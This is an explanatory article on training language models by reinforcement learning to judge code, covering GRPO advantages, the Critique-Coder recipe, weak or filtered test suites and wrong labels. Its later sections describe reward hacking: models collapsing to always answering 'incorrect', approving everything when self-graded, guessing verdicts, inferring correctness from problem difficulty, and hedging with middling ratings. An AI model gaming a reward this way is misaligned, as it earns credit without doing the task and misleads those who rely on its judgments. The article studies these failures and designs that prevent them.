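# Training language models to judge code with reinforcement learning, and whether it makes them write better code

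## How models learn to code from tests, and where judgments come in

A large language model writes a program, like any other text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing text and code, which teaches it to continue such text plausibly. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token, and one complete output a rollout.

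Code suits this kind of training because a computer can score a program by running it on tests. More recently, researchers have added another exercise, the judgment task. The model receives a problem and a finished program (a candidate solution), writes an assessment of the program, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. It earns a reward when the verdict agrees with the test results. Researchers don't yet know whether practice at judging programs also makes a model better at writing them.

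### Rewards from tests

In one round of ordinary training, the training software puts a programming problem into a prompt, and the policy samples several rollouts, each typically a long stretch of reasoning followed by a block of code. A script extracts the code, runs it on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The result is the test reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, and the software moves on to other problems. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, because a fixed rule computes the reward without the opinion of a human or a second model.

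*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a large run of this type. DeepSeek trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. The training software checked the model's solutions to programming competition problems against predefined test cases. An equally weighted format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags.

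The simplest test reward is all or nothing: 1 if the program passes every test, 0 otherwise. Another option is to reward the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes 18 out of 24 earns 0.75. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this fractional reward for the writing half of a training mix that also contains judgment tasks. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all-or-nothing rewards are sparse, since a program that fails one test scores the same as a program that fails them all. But it also shows that simply adding up partial credit biases the updates toward easy tests, at the expense of progress on the hard ones.

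Either way, the reward is only as accurate as the tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe a task that asked for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but it still passed all the tests that came with the problem. When Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The tests in training data can miss errors too. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly added tests aimed at existing candidate solutions, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt dropped from 43.80% to 31.22%.

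One way to avoid this problem is to replace tests with a program verifier, which checks a proof that the code meets a formal specification on all inputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models this way in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, but the method requires a formal specification, which most programming problems lack. Test quality also affects training on judgment tasks, because the correct-or-incorrect label used to score a verdict comes from running the same sort of tests. A thin test suite will therefore reward a model both for writing the faulty set-based program and for approving it.

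### The GRPO update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If every rollout on an easy problem earns 1, none of them deserves special reinforcement, whereas a lone success on a hard problem probably does. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the result of that comparison is the rollout's advantage. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets the baseline from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward. The advantage of rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

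$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.

Take eight rollouts, the group size in Critique-Coder, and suppose that two programs pass all their tests and six fail. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives:

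| Programs passing, out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

An attempt with the rarer outcome always has a larger effect on the policy's update than one with the more common outcome. A single success among eight attempts has a large effect, and so does a single failure among eight on a problem the policy usually solves.

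The advantages then enter an objective that the update tries to increase. Each token in a rollout with advantage $A$ contributes

$$\min(\rho A,\ \bar{\rho} A)$$

and the objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group. Here $\rho$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to the token, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled it, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same ratio clipped so that it never leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Raising $\rho$ increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clipping keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.01 gains nothing further once it reaches 0.012. (The original version also subtracts a penalty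 for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Some later variants drop it.)

Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. If a program fails because of one wrong comparison sign, the update makes its correct lines less likely too, and the signal concentrates on the lines that determine whether the program passes only after many rollouts. Similarly, when a model judging code reaches the right verdict, the update reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any that was unsound.

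In the first and last rows of the table, all eight rewards are equal. Every reward therefore equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to get 0 instead of an undefined 0/0.) Such groups are common. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts on which every rollout succeeds keeps growing during training, which leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch. Its remedy is to sample more prompts than needed and discard those on which the rollouts all succeed or all fail. In the DAPO experiments, which were on mathematics, this was the last of several changes, and it raised the score on a contest benchmark from 42 to 50.

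Filtering saves computation, but it doesn't make the discarded problems useful for training. The policy learns nothing about writing code from a problem it never solves, no matter how often it tries. The problem may still be usable as a judgment task, because a model that cannot solve a problem can sometimes tell that a particular answer is wrong. Its eight verdicts on one program can differ even when all eight of its attempts to write a program fail.

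### Three uses of a judgment

Researchers use models to judge code in three quite different arrangements, and a result about one of them often says little about the others.

In the setup studied here, the model that writes code is also trained to judge it. It earns a reward when its verdict on a program matches the test results, and the resulting update changes the same weights it uses to write code. The training succeeds if the model then solves more programming problems, even if the verdicts are never used afterwards.

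A critic model is usually a separate model that assesses code or writes criticism of it for a person or another model. Training the critic doesn't change the weights of the code-writing model. A good critic may well lead to better programs, because the code-writing model revises its work in response to the criticism, but better programs produced this way aren't evidence that the code-writing model has learned anything.

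A model's judgments can also replace tests, either as the reward or as a way to pick the best of several candidate programs. They can help with the many programming tasks that have no trustworthy tests, where *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) notes that the standard reward is impossible to compute. The danger is reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, even if it is wrong. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks for this reason, and because retraining them takes substantial resources. Wang and colleagues likewise write that learned reward models give denser feedback but can pull the policy away from correctness.

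A judgment task does not carry that risk, because tests still determine whether a verdict is correct, and a persuasive critique with the wrong verdict earns no reward. The task still needs tests or some other source of labels, so it does not solve a shortage of them.

### Why transfer is an open question

Transfer means that training on one skill improves another. It is reasonable to expect transfer between judging and writing code, because both draw on the same knowledge. To reject ChatGPT's program for the two lists, a judge has to understand what the problem asks for, follow what the code does, and know that a set does not keep its elements in order. A writer who applied that knowledge would not have made the mistake. Reasoning models also do a lot of checking before they give a final answer. DeepSeek's model learned to verify and reflect on its work while being rewarded only for correct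 answers and proper format. If training a model to judge code improves that checking, the model could also write better programs.

The required outputs are very different, though. A verdict is one of two words, so guessing earns the reward half the time if there are equal numbers of right and wrong programs, while a written program has to be right throughout. A judge can reject a program by finding one failing input, which may not show how to repair the code, let alone how to find an algorithm that works. If the amount of training is fixed, every judgment task also takes the place of a writing task, so judging has to help more than the writing practice it replaces.

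Comparisons between existing models do not settle whether learning to judge code makes a model better at writing it. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) scored models on writing programs, repairing them, predicting what a program outputs, and predicting the right output from the problem statement alone. Scores on the four tasks were correlated, but the gaps between models varied from task to task. For instance, Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 at predicting the right output from the problem statement but was relatively weaker at writing code. The correlation is weak evidence that learning one skill improves another, since a bigger or better-trained model tends to be better at everything.

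Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, by training one skill and measuring the other in mathematics. They found that training models to produce better answers did not make them correspondingly better at judging those answers, even on the same problems. So shared knowledge does not guarantee transfer, at least in that direction. They said it was still largely unexplored how training a model to judge answers affects its ability to produce them.

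### How researchers measure coding ability

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The two can differ a good deal. On the training problems for Critique-Coder, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B had a pass@1 of 43.72% and a pass@4 of 52.98% before further training.

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in this research:

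- LiveCodeBench takes problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and tags each with its release date, so that testers can restrict themselves to problems newer than a model's training data.
- EvalPlus, by Liu and colleagues, adds many more tests to two older collections of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974 in its original form, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026)).
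- BigCodeBench, by Zhuo, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeBench*, has 1,140 tasks that call on functions from 139 software libraries, and its Instruct variant states each task as a short plain-language instruction.
- Aider-Polyglot consists of 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages and, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains, allows a second attempt after showing the model its test errors.
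- CodeContests, which Google DeepMind released with *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), offers about 10,000 competition problems for training, plus 107 for validation and 165 for testing.
- *SWE-bench* (2023) draws 2,294 tasks from real issues in 12 Python projects, and a model has to edit the existing codebase so that tests for the fix pass and the older tests still do.

Old scores on these benchmarks do not show what today's strongest models can do. In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench resolved 1.96% of the issues. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems reviewed by engineers, was 80.9%, and the benchmark was no longer informative at that level. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve. Of these, 59.4%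 had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, and every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

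Research on judgment training uses benchmarks for a more modest purpose, which is to compare two copies of the same small model, one trained with judgments and one without. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters for Critique-Coder, and Chen and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion, all much smaller than frontier models. Memorized problems distort such a comparison less, since both copies start from the same weights. Flawed tests still add noise, so differences of only a point or two call for caution.

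## The basic recipe, from test results to a judgment reward

Ruan and colleagues trained Critique-Coder with a method they call critique reinforcement learning. They presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and released the trained models and the judgment data. The method starts from an ordinary collection of programming problems with tests and turns a fifth of them into judgment tasks. In these tasks, the model being trained judges another model's program rather than writing its own.

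### From a problem set to labelled programs

The problems come from *rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft dataset of competition-level programming problems. The human-written ones are from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder and from programming olympiads, and each has at least one reference solution. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote one function that generates test inputs of a chosen size and another that checks whether an input obeys the problem's constraints. The sizes go up to 100,000 (for example, a list of 100,000 numbers), because contests use large inputs to catch programs that give right answers too slowly. The expected output for each input is what the reference solution prints.

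Running tests like these on every rollout takes a long time. Ruan and colleagues therefore discarded every test longer than 200 tokens and randomly sampled up to 30 of the remaining ones for each problem:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 29,365 | 23,069 |
| Average tests per problem | 87 | 24 |
| Median tests per problem | 48 | 30 |
| Average length of a test input, in characters | 96,208 | 40 |

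The missing 6,296 problems presumably had no short tests. A 40-character input can hold about a dozen small numbers.

Next, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct wrote solutions to the problems. A script extracted the code block from each answer, discarded empty blocks, and ran the rest on the filtered tests. A program got the label True if it passed more than 80% of its tests, and False otherwise. Ruan and colleagues set the threshold below 100% because some tests run for so long that a correct program can time out on them.

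The GRPO update only changes the probabilities of tokens that the policy sampled itself. The candidate solution comes from another model but is part of the prompt, so the policy isn't trained to reproduce it. This differs from distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ruan and colleagues contrast their method with critique fine-tuning, an earlier approach in which the model learns to imitate critiques written by a teacher.

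The candidate solutions can still help by giving the policy working code for problems that the other model can solve but it can't. This probably matters little, since the policy's only feedback is whether its verdict matched the label.

### The prompt and the two rewards

The short judgment prompt contains a problem specification, a submitted solution, and an instruction to "determine whether the solution is correct and fully satisfies the specification." The model must end its response with `\conclusion{T}` if the solution is correct or `\conclusion{F}` if it is wrong. The template includes no tests, execution results or reference solution, so the model has to work out what the program does by reading it. The template also does not explicitly request a critique. The Qwen3 models assess the solution in the reasoning they write before answering, and the reward does not depend on the content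 of that reasoning.

Let $c$ be the verdict that a script extracts from the `\conclusion{}` field, and $c^*$ the label. The judgment reward is

$$R_{\text{judge}}(c, c^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rollout with no verdict also gets 0. (In the first phase of training, Ruan and colleagues multiply this reward by 0.8.) For a writing task, let $s$ be the program that the policy wrote, $\mathcal{T}$ its set of $N$ tests, and $K$ the number it passes. The test reward is

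$$R_{\text{test}}(s, \mathcal{T}) = \frac{K}{N}$$

The judgment reward takes much less computation during training, because the script only has to compare a letter with a stored label. It is also coarser, because each verdict earns either 0 or 1. GRPO can reinforce the better of eight failing programs when their pass rates differ, but if eight verdicts on one program are all the same, the group contributes nothing to the update.

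### One step of training

Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 items from the mixed dataset. Each item is either a problem with tests or a problem with a candidate solution and a label.
2. Sample eight rollouts from the policy for every item.
3. If the item is a judgment task, extract each verdict and compute $R_{\text{judge}}$. If it is a writing task, extract each program, run it on the tests and compute $R_{\text{test}}$.
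4. Convert the rewards into advantages.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, using all the rollouts in the batch.

Training makes one pass through the data, about 180 steps. The limit on rollout length is 16,000 tokens at first and rises to 32,000 once the rewards have leveled off. The clipping range, 0.8 to 1.3, leaves more room to raise a token's probability than to lower it, which is meant to encourage exploration.

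Ruan and colleagues write that the two kinds of reward jointly shape the advantage. But GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt, so a verdict is only compared with other verdicts on the same program. The two rewards are combined in the last step, when the model is updated on the whole batch.

### A worked example

Consider an invented problem. The input is a list of whole numbers, and the task is to print the largest sum of any non-empty run of neighboring elements. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2 the answer is 6, from the last two elements. A candidate solution reads:

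```python
n = int(input())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
best = current = 0
for x in a:
    current = max(0, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

The program keeps a running total, resets it to 0 whenever it would go negative, and remembers the highest total so far. This works if at least one element isn't negative. For −4, −2, −7, the program prints 0, but the right answer is −2, because the run can't be empty. The program would be correct if `best` started at the first element and `current` restarted from `x` instead of 0.

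Suppose the problem has 30 tests, five of which contain only negative numbers. The program passes the other 25, or 83.3%, so its label is True. If six of the 30 tests contained only negative numbers, it would pass exactly 80%, which isn't above the threshold, and the label would be False. The label can therefore depend on which tests are sampled. If a fifth of the tests in a large pool contain only negative numbers, a random sample of 30 includes five or fewer of them about 43% of the time.

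Suppose the label is True, and six of the policy's eight rollouts find the bug and answer F, while two miss it and answer T. The two that missed it earn 1 and have an advantage of +1.73, while the six that found it earn 0 and have an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes the policy more likely to overlook the bug next time. If the label had been False, the six would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73.

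The test reward handles the same program better than the judgment label, which is the same for the buggy and corrected versions. If the policy had written the buggy version in a writing task, it would have earned 0.83, and a corrected version would have earned 1, so there would still be some pressure to fix the bug.

### Programs that fail tests and still count as correct

How lenient the 80% rule is depends on the number of tests:

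| Tests for the problem | Passes needed for True | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 25 | 5 |

Since the median problem has 30 tests, at least half of the problems allow five failures. This is hard to reconcile with the question in the prompt, which is whether the program fully satisfies the specification, and with pass@1, which requires a program to pass every test. Bugs in special cases are the most likely to be missed because they affect few tests, and they are also the bugs that careful reading is most useful for catching.

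The concern about timeouts was reasonable, but the labelling script could have addressed it with a narrower rule that ignored tests that timed out and still rejected any program that printed a wrong answer. The program above would then have been labelled False. This rule would still not catch programs that really are too slow, which the filtering of tests had already made hard to detect.

### Slow programs and short tests

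The same invented problem has an obvious solution that is correct but slow. It tries every starting point and extends the run one element at a time. A list of 200 numbers takes about 20,000 additions, which is instant, but a list of 100,000 takes about 5 billion, far too many for a typical contest time limit. The filtering leaves no test long enough to make the program time out, so it passes every test and gets the label True, even though it would fail in a contest.

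A short test can still catch some slow programs, because a single input number such as 1,000,000,000 can force a program to loop a billion times. But for problems about long lists, large graphs or long strings, a limit of 200 tokens removes the tests that check efficiency.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant measurements of how much this matters. The researchers collected programs from three language models and from human contestants, determined which were correct using official tests or the contest sites' verdicts, and checked how well various generated test suites agreed. Of the incorrect programs, 30.0% of those by language models and 14.9% of those by humans failed because they exceeded the time limit. The next table shows what share of the programs that passed each suite were correct. The small tests are about ten inputs that a language model wrote by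 imitating the examples in the problem. The middle column adds program-generated inputs, which can be much larger, and the full suite adds inputs designed to break flawed or slow solutions.

| Author of the programs | Small tests only | With generated inputs | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
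| Human contestants | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% |

With small tests only, more than half of the 7B model's passing programs were wrong, and on the hardest problems only 8% were correct. Critique-Coder's filtered tests are probably better than these small tests, since there are up to 30 of them and they came from generator programs that checked the constraints. The model that supplied Critique-Coder's candidate solutions is also newer than any of these three. So 42% is too pessimistic an estimate for Critique-Coder, but these results make it likely that a substantial minority of its True labels are wrong, even before counting the errors added by the 80% rule.

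The structure of a test input matters as well as its size. He et al. give the example of a problem about summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, even large ones, because random trees are shallow. It becomes slow only on a tree that is one long chain. A person or a model has to come up with that test for the program's label to be right.

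### Wrong labels from ordinary test suites

Even without any filtering, public test suites accept many wrong programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran known correct and incorrect submissions through four widely used suites, covering 2,000 competition problems. On problems where a simple comparison of outputs is enough, the suites rejected between 76.3% and 85.7% of the incorrect submissions. They then had a language model study individual submissions and write inputs to break them. Adding those inputs to the best suite raised its rejection rate from 85.7% to 96.3%.

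The number of tests also matters, which is relevant to the cut from an average of 87 to 24. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports that every model it tested, including strong reasoning models, scored lower as the number of tests increased. The older *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that adding tests made by altering existing inputs, along with some filtering of problems, cut its dataset's false positive rate from 62% to 4%. However, the 4% doesn't count slow programs. According to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that pass those tests have the right logic but are too inefficient to pass human-written tests.

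Tests can also reject correct programs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked the AlphaCode dataset's tests against 1.72 million submissions with known results. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. One cause was invalid tests. Only 67.1% of the dataset's generated tests satisfied their problem's constraints. The other cause was that some problems have several right answers. If a task accepts any valid ordering of some items, a program can print one and fail because the reference solution printed another. Shi and colleagues found far fewer rejections of correct programs in the same dataset, but they had removed the invalid tests first and used custom checkers for problems with several right answers.

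Invalid tests should be less of a problem for Critique-Coder, because rStar-Coder checks its inputs. Questions with several right answers could be more of a problem. *rStar-Coder* describes a valid solution as one that reproduces the expected output exactly, whereas He and colleagues needed a special comparison function for 25.4% of their problems. If the labelling script compared outputs exactly, it labelled some correct programs False. The 80% threshold would have prevented this only for programs that happened to match the reference on most tests.

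### What wrong labels do to training

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic rewards, gives a simple way to estimate the damage. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that an incorrect response earns the reward, and $\rho^-$ the probability that a correct one is denied it. The average training signal then shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the tests for a writing task accept 20% of wrong programs and reject no correct ones, $J$ is 0.8. Judgment tasks are more sensitive to errors, because when a label is wrong, the wrong verdict is rewarded and the right one is not. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, both error rates equal $e$, and $J$ is $1 - 2e$.

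Suppose that 30 of 100 candidate solutions are correct and that the tests accept a fifth of the incorrect ones, in line with the rates in CodeHacker. Fourteen programs then get the wrong label, and they make up almost a third of the 44 programs labelled True. These 14 labels push the policy in the wrong direction and the other 86 push it in the right one, so $J$ is 0.72. Training can still make progress with this signal, and would mostly just be slower if the errors were random.

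They aren't random, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. It cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training on code, in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. In judgment tasks, such consistent errors can teach the policy lessons that are bad for writing code, as well as weakening the training signal. If slow programs are consistently labelled True, the policy can raise its reward by learning that speed doesn't matter, and if programs with rare bugs are usually labelled True, by learning to ignore those bugs.

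Experiments on training models to write code confirm that the quality of tests affects what a model learns, although the effects are modest. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, one of the models used for Critique-Coder, with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with an existing test suite and once with their own stricter tests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, pass@1 went from 38.5% before training to 37.0% with the existing suite and 39.4% with the stricter one, changes of only one or two problems. The gap was larger for pass@10, which was 57.1% with the existing suite and 64.8% with the stricter one. Wang and colleagues also found a small difference with a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 81.2% on medium-difficulty problems after training with their improved tests and 78.6% after training with the original ones.

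Critique-Coder could feasibly have used better labels. It cut the tests because of the computation needed to run them on every rollout, but a candidate solution needs labelling only once, before training starts. A fifth of the 23,069 problems is about 4,600, so with one candidate solution per problem and an average of 87 tests each, labelling would take around 400,000 program runs. The writing tasks already need about 3.5 million runs on the short tests in a single pass through the data. The long tests take more time per run, but Critique-Coder could have used them for labelling, with a generous time limit and a requirement to pass every test, and kept the short ones for the writing tasks.

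## How a judgment reward can be gamed, and designs that prevent it

Even with perfect labels, a model can collect much of the judgment reward without judging well, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

### Lucky guesses and wrong reasons

Suppose a model can tell whether a program is correct for 40% of the candidate solutions and guesses on the rest. If half of the programs are correct, its verdict is right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Correct guesses then make up 0.3 / 0.7 = 43% of the rewarded verdicts, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning before them as strongly as reasoning that found a real bug.

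A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. The flawed program in the previous section prints 0 when every number in the list is negative. A model might miss this, wrongly claim that the loop skips the last element, and answer F. If the label is False, the model earns the full reward. Training eventually discourages such reasoning, because a model that reports nonexistent bugs will also reject correct programs, but this takes many examples.

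Guesses are right less often when the model has more options to choose from. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to judge code by showing them two to five programs, exactly one of them fully correct, and asking which one it was. A random choice is right 32% of the time across the paper's mix of list lengths, and 20% of the time when there are five programs. A model that knew the answer for 40% of the five-program lists and guessed on the rest would be right 52% of the time, and 23% of its rewarded answers would be guesses. The drawback is that the model never has to decide whether a single program is good enough, because the prompt guarantees that one of them is correct.

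### The pull toward always answering "incorrect"

Guessing earns more when the labels are uneven. In Critique-Coder, the model that wrote the candidate solutions had a pass@1 of 32.20% on the training problems, so about two thirds of its programs were wrong, though the 80% rule labels some of these True. The paper describes no step that balances the two labels. If two thirds of the labels are False, a model that always answers "incorrect" earns about 0.67 on average. A model that reads every program carefully and judges 65% of them correctly could earn more by always answering "incorrect" instead.

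GRPO tends to push a weak judge toward always answering F. Suppose a model's verdicts are unrelated to the programs it judges. An update on a program labelled False makes F more likely, and an update on one labelled True makes T more likely by the same amount. Twice as many programs are labelled False, so the net effect favors F. As F becomes more common, more groups are unanimous. If the model answers F 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only F, and at 99%, 92% do. Once the model always answers F, the rewards within each group are equal, so they no longer push it to change.

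An occasional T verdict doesn't fix this either. When only one of eight verdicts is T, its advantage is +2.65 if the program is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. The update therefore makes T verdicts even rarer unless more than half of them are for correct programs.

This collapse has happened in practice, mostly in work on mathematics. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a critic model trained alongside a model that solves problems. The solver's early answers were mostly wrong, and the critic quickly learned to call everything incorrect. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports reward hacking when about 75% of the training examples were wrong, and relatively stable training on balanced data. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a model trained without balanced sampling ended up recognizing almost none of the correct answers, while it flagged almost 100% of the wrong ones. *CoVerRL* attributes this to differences in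 variety as well as in number. Correct answers tend to contain similar reasoning, whereas wrong ones differ a lot, so the model learned the features of wrong answers and lost the ability to recognize right ones.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model approves almost everything. This happens when the model's own verdicts serve as the reward for its answers, because it can then raise its reward by becoming more lenient. If tests supply the labels, a model that approves everything is rewarded only on the programs that are correct, but these can become a large share of the total. Chen and colleagues had each model judge its own current answers in mathematics. They note that these answers are often mostly incorrect early in training and mostly correct later, so a model that always gives the same verdict can get more reward from "incorrect" at first and from "correct"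 later.

Their remedy was to put equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in every batch of judgment tasks. Any constant verdict then earns 0.5 on average, and the pushes toward the two verdicts cancel out. *RL Tango* uses a milder correction. It keeps the uneven data but multiplies the advantages by a weight for each label, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples with that label. With 64 wrong answers and 32 right ones, the weights are 1/8 and 1/5.66, which gives the wrong answers a combined weight of 8 and the right ones 5.66. The imbalance shrinks from 2:1 to about 1.4:1.

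### Easy problems, hard problems and near misses

A model can still game the reward when the training set has equal numbers of correct and wrong programs overall. If 50 easy problems each come with a correct program and 50 hard ones each come with a wrong program, the model can get every verdict right by estimating how hard the problem is, without reading the code. *Heimdall* (2025), which trains a judge for mathematics, warns that problems whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong may teach the judge to be optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones.

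Balancing the labels within each problem prevents this, because a judge that looks only at the problem then does no better than chance. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models write eight solutions each to a mathematics problem and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. They prioritized problems of medium difficulty, where the 16 solutions included both right and wrong ones. Chen and colleagues balanced each batch rather than each problem, but they discarded problems for which all the answers were wrong and drew their examples from many different problems.

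Duo and colleagues also wanted errors that were nearly correct, since a model doesn't need to understand the problem to reject a program that prints nothing. Choosing problems of middling difficulty is only a rough way to find such errors, because a wrong solution can still be far from correct. For code, the share of tests a program passes is a more direct measure. Venkatkrishna and colleagues built a set of near misses from wrong programs that passed 70 to 90% of their tests. Critique-Coder's 80% rule would have counted many of these as correct. The best judge in *Aletheia*, with 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program 88.0% of the time when the wrong ones failed at least half of their tests, but only 66.8% when they were near misses.

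Whether training on near misses helps is less clear. The main training set in *Aletheia* contains none, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained their smallest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a mixture in which a quarter of the lists consisted of near misses. With their full training method, this judge scored 39.1% on near misses, compared with 40.7% for the version trained without them. With each of four other training methods, the score also changed by less than two points. A model this small may be too weak to find subtle bugs, so larger models may benefit more.

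Near misses also need better tests than obvious failures do, because a weak test suite is likely to label them True. Venkatkrishna and colleagues limited this risk by using only problems whose tests accepted over 90% of known correct submissions and rejected over 90% of known incorrect ones.

### Scoring programs in pairs

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate reward. Its method, V1-PairRL, trains one model both to write programs and to judge them two at a time. The model writes four programs for each problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Two of the programs then go into a single prompt, and the model rates each from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust).

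The software converts each rating to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $d$ be the distance between $v$ and $y$. Each program contributes

$$g(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - d & \text{if } d \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward for judging programs $A$ and $B$ is the average of the two contributions:

$$r = \frac{g(d_A) + g(d_B)}{2}$$

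So a rating earns something only if it is within 0.2 of the truth, and it earns more the closer it is.

Take the largest-sum problem again, and let A be the corrected program and B the one that fails on all-negative lists. Assume that a rating $s$ becomes $v = (s - 1)/9$, so that 1 maps to 0 and 10 maps to 1. If the model rates A at 9 and B at 3, then $v_A$ is 0.89, which is 0.11 away from 1 and contributes 0.89. B's value is 0.22, which is just outside the threshold and contributes nothing. The reward is 0.89 / 2 = 0.44. Other ratings give:

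| Rating of A (correct) | Rating of B (incorrect) | Reward | Reward without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The formula averages a separate pointwise reward for each program, so it does not reward putting the two in the right order. Rating both at 10 earns slightly more than rating them 9 and 3, even though only the second pair of ratings identifies the better program. Only the prompt puts the programs side by side, which lets the model see how they differ.

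#### Why middling scores earn nothing

The threshold is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse. Without it, a model that rates every program near the middle always earns a reward of about 0.5 and is never badly wrong, but its ratings are useless. They also trained a model with a pointwise version of the method, and report that its code writing collapsed when they left out the threshold.

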